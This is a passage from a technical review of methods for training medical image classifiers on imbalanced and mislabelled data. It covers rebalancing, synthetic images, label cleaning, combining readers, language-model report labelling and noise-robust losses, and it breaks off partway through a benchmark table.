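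Both GCL and cRT miss many more common lesions than plain training does. The two most common diagnoses in the test's source dataset are moles and melanomas, so the missed lesions can include cancers. Based on the group averages, in 10,000 patients with the same mix of lesions as the training set at an imbalance ratio of 100, GCL would recognise about 106 more rare lesions than plain training, 60 more intermediate ones and 1,580 fewer common ones. cRT would recognise about 56 more rare lesions and 330 fewer common ones. For each extra rare lesion recognised, GCL would miss about 15 more common ones and cRT about six. Which trade-off is better depends on what the rare lesions are and what happens to patients whose moles are misclassified.

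Some of the variation in the table is noise. Balanced softmax lowers scores on the common classes by 16 points at a ratio of 100, almost nothing at 200 and 16 points again at 500, a pattern no theory predicts. The rare classes together have only 300 test images, so sampling alone gives most rare-class figures a margin of error of about five points either way, and the researchers give no results from repeated training runs. They also left out methods that never beat plain training. The large gaps are believable, but the table can't reliably rank methods that are a few points apart.

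Gains were smaller where imbalance was milder. On gut endoscopy images with an imbalance ratio of 20, plain training reached 60% accuracy on the rare classes. GCL raised this to 66% without lowering accuracy on the other classes. Focal loss with effective-number weights reached 72%, but accuracy on the middle group fell from 93% to 85%.

The ranking changed when one image could have several diagnoses. On a set of retinal photographs with 29 classes, mean average precision was 0.48 with plain training, 0.52 with resampling, 0.49 with asymmetric loss and 0.17 with LDAM, which had almost stopped detecting the rarer diseases. On the CheXpert chest films, the printed average for plain training is 0.42, but the scores for its three groups average 0.49. If the group scores are right, none of the corrections beat plain training. One of the numbers must be a misprint, so we can't tell from the CheXpert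 results whether any correction helped.

If the network is already trained, logit adjustment is the natural method to try first, since it takes one subtraction per class. cRT is a reasonable second choice. GCL is worth the extra effort when the rare classes matter enough to justify more mistakes on the common ones.

### Other comparisons

*DAL* (2026), which proposes another loss for imbalanced medical images, cites a study in which such losses consistently beat plain cross-entropy. Results in *MONICA* and other direct tests are less consistent.

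Scholz and colleagues used brain scans of 1,174 patients with glioma, about 80% of them with the commonest type, and 1,542 retinal photographs labelled as no, early or advanced glaucoma. They built losses from the F1 score and from the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

| Training | Glioma | Glaucoma |
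|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Focal loss | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Class weights | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Oversampling | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Oversampling, with F1 loss added to cross-entropy | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The paper emphasises a 51% relative improvement in the F1 score for early glaucoma, from 0.37 to 0.56. Ordinary oversampling with cross-entropy reached 0.55, so the new loss contributed very little. Without cross-entropy, the F1 loss produced a score of zero for early glaucoma, and the correlation loss with oversampling produced a score of zero for healthy eyes.

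Newer tests, mostly outside medicine, show that the effect of resampling depends heavily on the dataset. *ART* (2025) repeated each comparison with 20 random seeds and measured the F1 score averaged over classes. Undersampling raised the score from 0.74 to 0.75 on a small tabular diabetes dataset, well within the variation between seeds, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.67 on an imbalanced set of handwritten digits. Random oversampling helped slightly on three of the five datasets and hurt on the other two.

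More worryingly, *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) found that, under severe imbalance, drawing all classes equally often lowered accuracy on the rare classes themselves. The study used everyday photographs and gave every sampling scheme the same images and starting weights, so only the make-up of the training batches differed. The likely cause is that the network memorised the few rare-class images it saw repeatedly. Retraining only the final layer should limit this risk, as should square-root sampling.

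All these methods are limited because rebalancing "cannot create missing diversity within rare classes," as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) puts it. If the ten training images of a disease all show its advanced stage, a weight of 500 only makes the network more confident about the advanced stage.

### Generated images

Generated images are meant to supply that diversity. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. In the older alternative, a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce images and another learns to detect the fakes, but the generator can settle on a few common forms of a disease and never produce the unusual ones.

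*Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) used about 50 real chest films of one rare finding in ChestX-ray14 to train a small add-on to a diffusion model, which then generated more films of the finding. The researchers added these to the training data and tested the classifiers on real images only. A moderate number of generated films improved the F1 score, and larger numbers brought diminishing returns. The labels of the starting films need checking, because many labels in ChestX-ray14 are wrong and a generator trained on mislabelled films would multiply the error.

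*One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) generated images of a rare lesion from a single example. The method learns general appearance from endoscopy images of common diseases and their written reports, then imitates the example. The paper reports that the generated images improved classifiers' performance at low false-positive rates. However, one image can't show how much a disease varies between patients, so the variation in the generated images has to come from elsewhere and may not match the variation among real patients.

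A generator of synthetic images also needs training data. For a competition on atypical mitoses (abnormal cell divisions), *Is Synthetic Image Augmentation Useful for Imbalanced Classification Problems?* (2025) trained a diffusion model first on two large collections of dog tissue, then on the small set of cells labelled as normal or atypical. The model could learn what dividing cells look like in general from the dog tissue, but it could learn the difference between normal and atypical divisions, which the classifier has to detect, only from the small labelled set.

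Tests of generated images should vary how many are added. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), on recognising genetic disorders from faces, added 433, 866, 1,298 or 1,727 generated faces to the same 1,289 real ones. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, which makes the amounts comparable. But the researchers sampled the generated faces only once, so their three training seeds show how much results vary with training, not with the sample of faces.

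Adding generated images of a rare disease also makes the disease more frequent in training, which can help whether or not the images contain anything new. Varying the number of generated images doesn't separate these two effects. The fair comparison is with ordinary oversampling that gives the disease the same share of the training batches. A generator that only outperforms training without oversampling may be no better than duplicating existing images.

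### Pretrained networks

The other way to deal with the shortage is to take a network already trained on a much larger collection and train it further on the rare disease, a step called fine-tuning. Researchers call very large networks of this kind foundation models. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) argues that they suit rare diseases because they can adapt to a new task from a few examples. Several leading teams in the Chagas competition used pretrained networks, which gives this argument some support.

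Pretraining on a small collection can reduce performance. *MONICA* tested several pretraining methods that learn from images without using labels, and performance dropped drastically. It attributes the drop to the limited number of images and the lack of guidance on settings. By contrast, the winning Chagas team had hundreds of thousands of recordings for pretraining.

Using a network pretrained on other kinds of images also has limits. *SciLT* (2026) found that fine-tuning foundation models did not improve results enough on imbalanced scientific images, including skin lesions, which look very different from the photographs most such models learn from. Li and Wang's skin classifier, which used features from a large general-purpose network, had a balanced accuracy of only 68% even without added label noise.

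Pretraining a network on relevant images improves its performance. The CXR-LT team that combined three corrections also used a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports to score six findings without labelled examples, achieving a mean average precision of 0.467 in the development phase.

The best way to fine-tune is unsettled. On a set of breast ultrasound images, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports an F1 score of 0.94 when developers trained only a small add-on and 0.91 when they retrained the whole network, but the better method varied between datasets. Testing on images from a single collection can also overstate a model's performance. The review reports that RETFound, a foundation model for retinal photographs, was fine-tuned on one collection of photographs of diabetic eye disease and had an AUROC of 0.943 on held-out images from that collection,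 but 0.822 on images from another. Diabetic eye disease is common, but for a rare disease there is often no second collection to reveal a drop of that size.

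## Correcting the labels themselves

Giving a rare class extra weight in training also increases the influence of every image mislabeled as that class. If many of those labels are wrong, paying experts to correct them may help more than changing how the network trains.

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on 5,000 everyday photographs in ten classes, with 30% of the training labels wrong. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test photographs.

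| Training | Noisy labels | After relabelling a third of the photographs | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.1% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| A method that resists memorising wrong labels | 67.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Network pretrained without labels | 78.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Relabelling raised the accuracy of plain training by 6.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the noise-resistant method. But pretraining added 14.6 points and took no expert time, so it is the better first step for a developer who has a suitable pretrained network. Relabelling after pretraining added 1.6 points out of a possible 2.0.

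Relabelling is most worthwhile when the errors follow a pattern that a network can learn. In Hekler and colleagues' study, networks trained on dermatologists' labels reproduced some of their mistakes, and more labels of the same kind would only have reinforced them. Rare classes are also good candidates because they have few labels to check. Random errors in a large class are seldom worth an expert's time, since thousands of correct examples outweigh them.

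### The options

Experts can realistically re-read all of a test set or a single rare class, but rarely a whole collection. At one minute per film, the 112,120 films of ChestX-ray14 would take one radiologist about 1,870 hours, or 47 working weeks. Developers of large collections therefore have to choose which part to re-read.

Collecting several readings per case multiplies the cost and helps only if the readers make different mistakes. If three readers each miss 20% of cases independently, their majority vote misses about 10%, but if all three overlook the same faint cases, the majority vote still misses 20%.

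When an image is ambiguous, a biopsy or blood test gives a more reliable label than any number of readers. In Hekler's study, even the majority vote of many dermatologists was wrong on a third of the lesions. But doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so a dataset limited to biopsied lesions contains hardly any ordinary moles. If developers add moles without a biopsy, the network may learn to recognise the lesions that doctors choose to biopsy.

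Follow-up can help correct some labels. A lesion that hasn't changed in two years is probably harmless, and a chest film labelled healthy is worth rechecking if the patient is diagnosed with lung cancer three months later. But the tumour may have been invisible on the first film, and patients who move to another hospital drop out of the records.

### Active label cleaning

Bernhardt and colleagues' method, active label cleaning, uses a network to decide which labels experts should check first:

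1. Train a network on the noisy labels, preferably with pretraining or another protection against memorising them.
2. Give every image a score that is high when its label is probably wrong and the right answer looks clear.
3. Send the highest-scoring image to a reader and add the new label to the recorded one. Keep asking further readers until one class has more labels than any other.
4. Move on to the next image, updating the network from time to time with the corrected labels, until the budget runs out.

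The score is the cross-entropy of the recorded label minus the entropy of the network's probabilities:

score = −log p(recorded class) − H, where H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The sum runs over all classes c. H is zero when the network is certain and largest when it considers all classes equally likely. Here are four imaginary lesions, all recorded as moles:

| Probability of mole / melanoma / dermatofibroma | −log p(mole) | H | Score |
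|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 / 0.50 / 0.45 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The first two labels seem equally likely to be wrong, but readers will probably agree on the first lesion sooner, so they review it first.

The stopping rule counts the recorded label as a vote. One reader who agrees with the label settles the case, while changing it takes at least two readings. This prevents one careless reader from changing a correct label, but it also makes wrong labels on hard cases difficult to correct. For example, if two-thirds of readers would call a film positive but its recorded label is negative, both new readers have to say "positive" to change the label, which happens only 44% of the time.

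For a medical test, Bernhardt and colleagues built a collection called NoisyCXR from 26,684 ChestX-ray14 films. Radiologists had already re-read these films for a competition on pneumonia, and the researchers treated the new labels as the truth. Of the 808 films with an original label of "pneumonia", the radiologists had rejected 441. Another 12,539 films had labels such as "consolidation", which may or may not mean pneumonia. The researchers gave 90% of these the correct label and flipped the rest. The result was:

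| NoisyCXR label | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia-like | 3,956 | 1,296 | 25% |
| Not pneumonia-like | 19,376 | 2,056 | 10% |

Ranking the films with a conventionally trained network raised the share of correct labels to 90% with a third of the readings that random selection needed. The largest reduction in any experiment was fourfold. The threefold reduction applies only to the start of correcting the labels. Because 87% were already correct, reaching 90% meant fixing only about 680 of the 3,352 errors, presumably the most obvious ones.

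The readers were also simulated. They always gave the reference label on clear films and varied only on those the radiologists had been unsure about. The researchers had created more than a third of the wrong labels by flipping labels at random, and a network can detect random errors more easily than systematic ones. The saving in a real hospital could therefore be smaller.

The ambiguity term made little difference on these films, so the researchers left it out. With only two classes, it can't change the order of the films on which the network disagrees with the recorded label.

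Unlike automatic correction, the method never changes a label without a human reading, but like confident learning, it can overlook errors that the network has learned to reproduce. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation data first, and one of their experiments with photographs supports this. With 40% of the evaluation labels wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored higher than one with 69.9%. After a tenth of the images were relabelled, the better classifier scored slightly higher. To keep such a test fair, developers should train the ranking network on the test set alone and leave that network out of the comparison.

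*Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) adapts label correction to rare classes. Its method first sets aside the examples whose labels look clean. An expert then relabels batches of the remaining examples, chosen for how much they should improve the classifier, which is retrained after each batch.

### Spending 1,000 readings

For a rare class, developers can get much of the benefit without a ranking network by re-reading the films recorded as positive. Suppose a collection has 20,000 films and the same error rates as the 10,000 films in the first section. Of its 200 diseased patients, 180 are labeled correctly, and 990 healthy patients are recorded as diseased. The hospital can afford 1,000 readings by a reader who makes no mistakes.

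| | Before | 1,000 films at random | 1,000 recorded positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives removed | | 50 | 846 |
| Missed cases found | | 1 | 0 |
| Films labelled diseased | 1,170 | 1,121 | 324 |
| Share of these that are right | 15% | 16% | 56% |

Random re-reading corrects very few labels here, because 94% of the readings go to films recorded as healthy, and nearly all of those labels are correct. Re-reading only the recorded positives has less of an advantage when the class is more common. In NoisyCXR, 1,000 readings of recorded positives would correct 247 labels, compared with 126 for films chosen at random.

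Real readers make mistakes, so a second reader should confirm each change. Each corrected label then requires two readings, so the 1,000 readings would remove about 460 false positives instead of 846.

Re-reading recorded positives never finds a missed case. It would correct few errors in the Chagas data, where most positive labels seem to be right and many infected patients probably have negative ones. Missed cases are best sought among the recorded negatives that a network scores highest. Confirming a reader's findings matters even more for recorded negatives than for positives. If a reader sees disease in 2% of healthy films and one in 1,000 recorded negatives is a missed case, re-reading 1,000 randomly chosen negatives would yield about 20 false alarms and one real case.

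Both the positive and the negative cases in a test set need to be re-read. Correcting only the positives would leave every missed case labelled healthy, and a classifier that detected one would be marked wrong.

### Combining several readers

The simplest way to combine readings is a majority vote, which treats all readers as equally reliable. The Dawid–Skene model instead estimates each reader's error rates and weights the votes accordingly.

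Suppose 20% of films show a disease. Reader A is experienced, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Readers B and C are trainees, with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A calls a film positive and the trainees call it negative. The majority vote is negative, but by Bayes' rule,

odds of disease = (0.20/0.80) × (0.90/0.02) × (0.40/0.90) × (0.40/0.90) = 2.2

This is a probability of 69%, so the model's label matches A's. At a prevalence of 2%, the same votes would give only 15%.

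Nobody knows the readers' error rates in advance, so the model estimates them from the votes in a loop:

1. Start with the majority vote as a provisional answer for every film.
2. Compare each reader with these answers to estimate sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence of the disease.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability of disease for every film.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities until they stop changing. The film above would count as 0.69 of a diseased case and 0.31 of a healthy one.

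The model treats readers' errors as independent. If B and C trained together and overlook the same signs, it counts their shared errors as evidence that their label is correct.

The model also needs at least three readers. When two readers answer a yes-or-no question, there are four possible pairs of answers. The frequencies of these pairs must add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. The model has five unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates per reader. With three readers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

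Fytas and colleagues applied several rules to their two radiologists' readings of the 650 chest films and compared the results with the senior radiologist's adjudicated labels. The table gives kappa for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

| Rule | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if either reader says so | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
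| Positive only if both say so | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Dawid–Skene did poorly, as expected with two readers. The "either" rule did well, probably because the senior radiologist usually confirmed a finding that one reader had missed, as in the CXR-LT challenge. But the researchers had selected the films to reduce class imbalance. If 99% of films were healthy and each reader had a 2% false-alarm rate, the "either" rule would mislabel about 390 of the 9,900 healthy films in every 10,000.

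Soft labels keep the disagreement. If three of five readers call a film positive, its label becomes 0.6, and the loss is

loss = −0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.6, so training no longer pushes the network towards certainty on a film that divided the experts.

Raw vote shares are a serious problem for rare diseases because they train the network to predict the average reader's vote, including false alarms. Suppose three readers, each with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, label 100 diseased and 9,900 healthy films. The soft labels add up to 198 positive cases for the healthy films and 90 for the diseased ones. If the readers err independently, a majority vote leaves about 12 false positives and 97 true positives. Using the Dawid–Skene probabilities as soft labels keeps the uncertainty and accounts for the readers' error rates.

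### Language models as report labellers

Using software to re-read the written reports is far cheaper than having radiologists re-read the images. The older programs are the rule-based CheXpert labeller and CheXbert, a small language model trained on automatic labels and expert annotations. The table compares their F1 scores with those of newer language models. Each study calculated F1 differently, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

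| Reports | Rules | CheXbert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chest X-ray reports (Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 (GPT-4o) |
| 687 chest X-ray reports (Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 (small, fine-tuned) |
| 685 chest X-ray reports (Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 (small, fine-tuned) |
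| 200 reports from another hospital (Yu and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 (same model) |
| 2,923 CT reports on lung clots (Fink and colleagues) | 0.81 | not tested | 0.98 (best models) |

Large language models are clearly better than rules, but small ones aren't always. Yu and colleagues gave two general models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a prompt and one worked example. The models scored 0.72 and 0.69 on the 685 reports, well below the rule-based program. The same two models at least matched that program in Jiang's test on positive findings, so the prompt and the scoring matter a great deal.

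GPT-4o's lead in Jiang and colleagues' test comes largely from less common findings. It scored 0.81 against CheXbert's 0.70 when all 13 findings counted equally, but the gap narrowed to 0.93 against 0.90 when the findings were pooled, which gives common ones more weight. GPT-4o was slightly worse than both older programs at recognising findings that a report explicitly ruled out.

CheXbert's good results on the 685 and 687 reports may partly reflect errors in the test labels. Both sets come from the same expert-labelled part of MIMIC-CXR, where Jiang and colleagues found labelling errors, including findings that the reports mentioned but the annotator had left blank.

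A language model that runs on a hospital's own computer can be enough. In Fink's study, one such model, Falcon3-10b, matched GPT-4.1-mini. Applying the rules first and using a language model only where the rules failed raised F1 to 0.99 and cut labelling time from the radiologists' 32 hours to one hour. The evaluation favoured this design, because the reference labels were the rules' own output with the failures corrected. However, an audit of 400 entries that the rules had accepted found no errors.

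The strongest evidence that language models can clean an existing dataset comes from the chest CT collection CT-RATE. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* compared GPT-5.4's labels for 24,434 reports with the originals and found that they disagreed on 3.6% of the labels, or about 15,800. Radiologists reviewed a sample of these disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases. Nearly a third of the disagreements concerned enlarged lymph nodes, and for these the radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases. Many of the original labels were apparently positive for enlargement just because the report mentioned small nodes. A majority vote of three language models did better than GPT-5.4 alone, with an F1 of 96.0% against 95.1%.

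Under the prompt in that study, "possible" findings counted as present. This can do harm when a disease is rare, because it adds false positives to a very small class. In a simulation at 10% prevalence, Chavoshi and colleagues found that raising a labeller's specificity from 90% to 100% reduced the uncertainty in a classifier's measured sensitivity by up to 24 points, while the same improvement in the labeller's sensitivity reduced it by at most 6.

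Better labels from reports have so far improved image classifiers modestly. In *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024) raised label F1 by 3.6 points over competing software and the resulting classifier's AUROC by 1.1 points. Part of that gain came from extra details, such as the location of each finding. *More performant and scalable* (2025) found that a CT network trained on labels from a language model performed about as well as networks trained on much more expensive annotations.

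### What a perfect reading of the report can't fix

The benefit of reading reports to correct a dataset depends on where its errors come from. Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports for 71 MIMIC-CXR films on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label, and the report supported the radiologist in 61. A good language model could have corrected most of those labels, but it can't recover a finding the report omits.

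Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the films and the reports separately, then compared the two sets of labels. Of 794 findings on the films, 469 (59%) were negative in the report labels. Of 618 findings in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative in the image labels. For consolidation, the two people labelling the reports agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa 0.94), but their labels agreed much less with those from the images (about 0.22), so consistent report labels can still describe the image poorly.

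Not every mismatch is an error in the report, because the image readers lacked the patients' histories and often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.15 for atelectasis.

The gap between report-derived and expert labels varies between findings on knee scans. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) compares labels that Claude Opus 4.5 extracted from reports with expert labels for 58 scans. The table covers only knees in which the experts saw the finding.

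| Finding | Knees | Present in report | Absent in report | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn anterior cruciate ligament | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluid in the joint | 35 | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| Inflamed joint lining | 27 | 11 | 2 | 14 |

The reports were an excellent source of labels for torn ligaments, which often determine treatment, but they missed nearly half of the knees with fluid. Some of the "absent" labels may be extraction errors, since nobody checked the language model's output against the reports. Others probably reflect small amounts of fluid that the radiologist considered normal.

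An image network trained on these report labels ranked knees for fluid more accurately than the labels did (AUROC 0.96 versus 0.82). Unlike a yes-or-no statement, a continuous score can place a small amount of fluid between none and a lot. Averaging the report labels with the network's predictions raised the mean AUROC against the experts from 0.89 to 0.93 across 12 findings.

The better labels didn't improve the classifier. On the competition's hidden test set, Kooklan's network scored 0.872 when trained on the averaged labels and 0.877 when trained on the report labels alone. He trained each version only once, so variation between runs could have hidden a small benefit.

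## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

When nobody can correct the labels, developers can change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. Most methods rely on the fact that networks usually learn general patterns before they learn individual wrong labels. These methods often work very well when researchers add artificial errors to a clean dataset, but few of them beat plain training that stops at the right moment on real clinical labels.

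### Stopping early

The simplest protection is to stop training before the network memorises the wrong labels:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy on the validation set and save the network if it is the best so far.
2. Stop when accuracy has not improved for a fixed number of epochs, known as the patience.
3. Go back to the best saved version, or checkpoint.

The validation labels usually contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that this need not matter if the noise is symmetric. With c classes and a noise rate of η,

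error measured on noisy labels = true error × [1 − cη/(c − 1)] + η

With nine classes and half the labels wrong, the bracketed term is 0.44. A network with a true error of 6% would have a measured error of 53%, and one with a true error of 48% would measure 71%. Both measured errors are high, but the better network still has the lower one.

In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that a perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels if cases in each class get the correct label more often than any single wrong one, even when the noise differs between classes. They also calculate that 1,000 noisy validation cases are enough to be 99% sure that a network's accuracy on unlimited noisy data is at most 4.8 percentage points below the measured value. The uncertainty in true accuracy can be larger.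 If 30% of diseased patients are labeled "healthy" and 20% of healthy patients are labeled "diseased", a classifier 4.8 points short of the best possible noisy accuracy could be wrong about up to 12% of patients.

One-sided label errors can make the worse of two imperfect classifiers score higher. Suppose 30% of diseased patients are labeled "healthy" and all healthy patients are labeled correctly. A new version of a network detects ten more diseased patients and raises five more false alarms, so it makes five more correct diagnoses. For a diseased patient, a detection matches the noisy label 70% of the time and a miss matches it 30% of the time, so the ten detections add only four matches on average. The five false alarms remove five, so the better version scores slightly lower. Toner and Storkey's proof covers only symmetric noise, although in their experiments on standard image collections,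 noisy validation labels also worked well under asymmetric noise.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, a method for choosing when to stop training. It tracks how much the network's predictions for its training examples change between epochs. Because it needs no validation set, it leaves more data for training, which is useful when the dataset is small.

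### Label smoothing and robust losses

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one. With K classes and a small constant ε,

target for the recorded class = 1 − ε + ε/K

target for every other class = ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and seven classes, label smoothing sets the target to 0.914 for the recorded class and 0.014 for each of the others. Like other soft labels, these targets make the network less confident but don't prevent it from memorising a wrong label. If the network gives the recorded class a probability of 1%, the gradient pushing that class's score upward is still 0.90, compared with 0.99 under plain training. In Li and Wang's skin-lesion tests, label smoothing raised balanced accuracy by only 0.9 points with 40% symmetric noise and 1.5 points with 40% asymmetric noise.

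Robust losses reduce the pull itself. Li and Tarroni (2024), in *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning*, use generalised cross-entropy, where p is the probability of the recorded class and q is a constant between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1 no matter how far the prediction is from the label.

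Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a second term to the ordinary loss, with the roles of prediction and label reversed:

reverse cross-entropy = −Σ p_c × log(target for class c)

The target for every class except the recorded one is 0, which has no logarithm, so developers use a fixed number such as −4 in place of the logarithm. With −4, the term equals 4 × (1 − p). The table shows how strongly training on one image changes the score of its recorded class under each loss.

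| Probability of the recorded class | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Under cross-entropy, an image has the most influence when the network is almost sure that its label is wrong. Under the other two losses, such an image has almost no influence. This helps if the label is wrong, but an unusual melanoma with a correct label loses its influence too. Toner and Storkey note that networks trained with some robust losses learn too little for this reason, while those trained with others, including generalised cross-entropy, can still memorise wrong labels. SCE keeps the ordinary cross-entropy term so that the network continues to learn hard classes, but wrong labels therefore still have some influence.

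### Early-learning regularisation

Early-learning regularisation (ELR) rewards a network for sticking to its earlier predictions. During training, it keeps a running average t of the predictions for each image and adds a term to the loss:

loss = −log p(recorded class) + λ × log(1 − Σ p_c t_c)

The sum is large when the current probabilities p_c agree with the running average, and the added term is then strongly negative.

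Suppose a melanoma is mislabeled as a mole, and the network has given melanoma a probability of 0.9 throughout the early epochs. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the melanoma score down with a magnitude of 0.9. The gradient of the added loss term, with weight λ = 3, pushes it up with a magnitude of 1.2, so the network keeps its correct answer.

The same calculation applies when the label is right and the early prediction is wrong. If the network initially mistook an atypical melanoma for a mole, ELR helps preserve that error.

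### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If developers know how often each class gets each wrong label, they can account for those errors in the loss. Forward correction multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by a matrix of these error rates, called the transition matrix, before comparing them with the recorded label. The network can then learn to predict the disease, while the matrix handles the labelling errors.

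Take the flip rates used earlier, with 30% of diseased patients recorded as healthy and 20% of healthy patients recorded as diseased. If the network gives a film a 99% probability of disease,

probability of the label "healthy" = 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.305

If the label is "healthy", the loss is −log 0.305, or 1.2, compared with 4.6 under plain training. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to the network's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.016. The label should have less effect on training because "healthy" is weak evidence against the disease if 30% of diseased patients are given that label.

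The backward correction changes the losses instead, using the inverse of the matrix:

loss for the label "diseased" = 1.6 × loss(diseased) − 0.6 × loss(healthy)

loss for the label "healthy" = 1.4 × loss(healthy) − 0.4 × loss(diseased)

For a diseased patient, the average is 0.7 times the first line plus 0.3 times the second. The healthy terms cancel, leaving loss(diseased), the same loss a correct label would give. But the negative terms can make training unstable, because a network can lower its loss without limit by giving the class in a negative term a probability near zero.

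Both corrections depend on an accurate matrix. If the true flip rate for diseased patients were 10% and the developers assumed 30%, a network trained with the forward correction would estimate a 70% probability of disease when the true probability was 50%. An audit can supply the flip rates, but the margins of error may be wide. Software can also estimate the rates from a network's average output for anchor points, which are images that almost certainly belong to one class. Two newer methods don't need anchor points. T-Revision adjusts a rough matrix during training, and VolMinNet learns the matrix and the classifier together. Ma and colleagues found that VolMinNet's estimates became much less accurate once symmetric noise exceeded 50%.

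### Co-teaching and DivideMix

Another approach is to train mainly on examples whose labels are probably right. Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest losses, since a network usually fits correct labels first. If one network chose its own examples, its early mistakes would reinforce themselves, so Co-teaching uses two networks with different random starting weights:

1. Give both networks the same batch of, say, 32 images.
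2. Each network ranks the images by loss and sets aside a fixed share with the highest losses, called the forget rate. With a forget rate of 25%, it keeps 24 images.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other one kept.
4. The forget rate starts at zero and rises over the first epochs, so that the networks learn the general patterns before they reject anything.

Co-teaching needs about twice the computing power of plain training, and it throws the rejected images away. DivideMix discards only their labels:

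1. Train two networks briefly on all the labels.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all training examples. Each example then has a probability of belonging to the low-loss group.
3. Treat the examples that probably belong to the low-loss group as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. Each network uses the division made by the other.
4. For each unlabelled image, average the two networks' predictions over several altered copies, and use the result as a new label. The labelled images get a blend of the recorded label and the prediction.
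5. Train on mixtures of pairs of images and their labels, which makes individual images harder to memorise.

The fourth step lets DivideMix learn from mislabelled images, provided that the networks' own answers are mostly right.

### The LNMBench benchmark

In December 2025, Ma and colleagues published LNMBench, which compares plain training with ten methods, using the same type of network and three training runs for each. T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate a transition matrix. SCE changes the loss, and CDR restricts updates of the weights that are not needed to fit the correct labels. The comparison also includes Co-teaching and three related methods. Co-teaching+ trains on examples where the two networks disagree, JoCoR encourages the networks to agree, and CoDis favours low-loss examples to which they assign very different probabilities. DivideMix and DISC also relabel suspect examples.

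Four of the seven datasets had artificial label noise at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. These were PathMNIST (bowel tissue), DermaMNIST (the HAM10000 skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (abdominal organs). All four had instance-dependent noise, and PathMNIST also had symmetric noise.

The other three datasets have real labelling errors. DRTiD contains 3,100 photographs of the retina from community screening for diabetic eye disease. Health workers labelled the training images, and experts labelled the test images by consensus. Kaggle DR+ covers the same disease. For CheXpert, the researchers used five findings and only films with a single label.

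The benchmark reports accuracy in three ways. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, which a developer can identify only with correct test labels. "Validation" is the test accuracy of the checkpoint that scored highest on noisy validation labels. "Last" is the average test accuracy over the final epochs. Each cell lists the three percentages in that order.

| Method | PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent noise | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
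|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77 / 76 / 57 | 61 / 59 / 46 | 71 / 67 / 66 | 43 / 34 / 37 |
| T-Revision | 74 / 63 / 53 | 54 / 54 / 40 | 58 / 58 / 58 | 41 / 36 / 34 |
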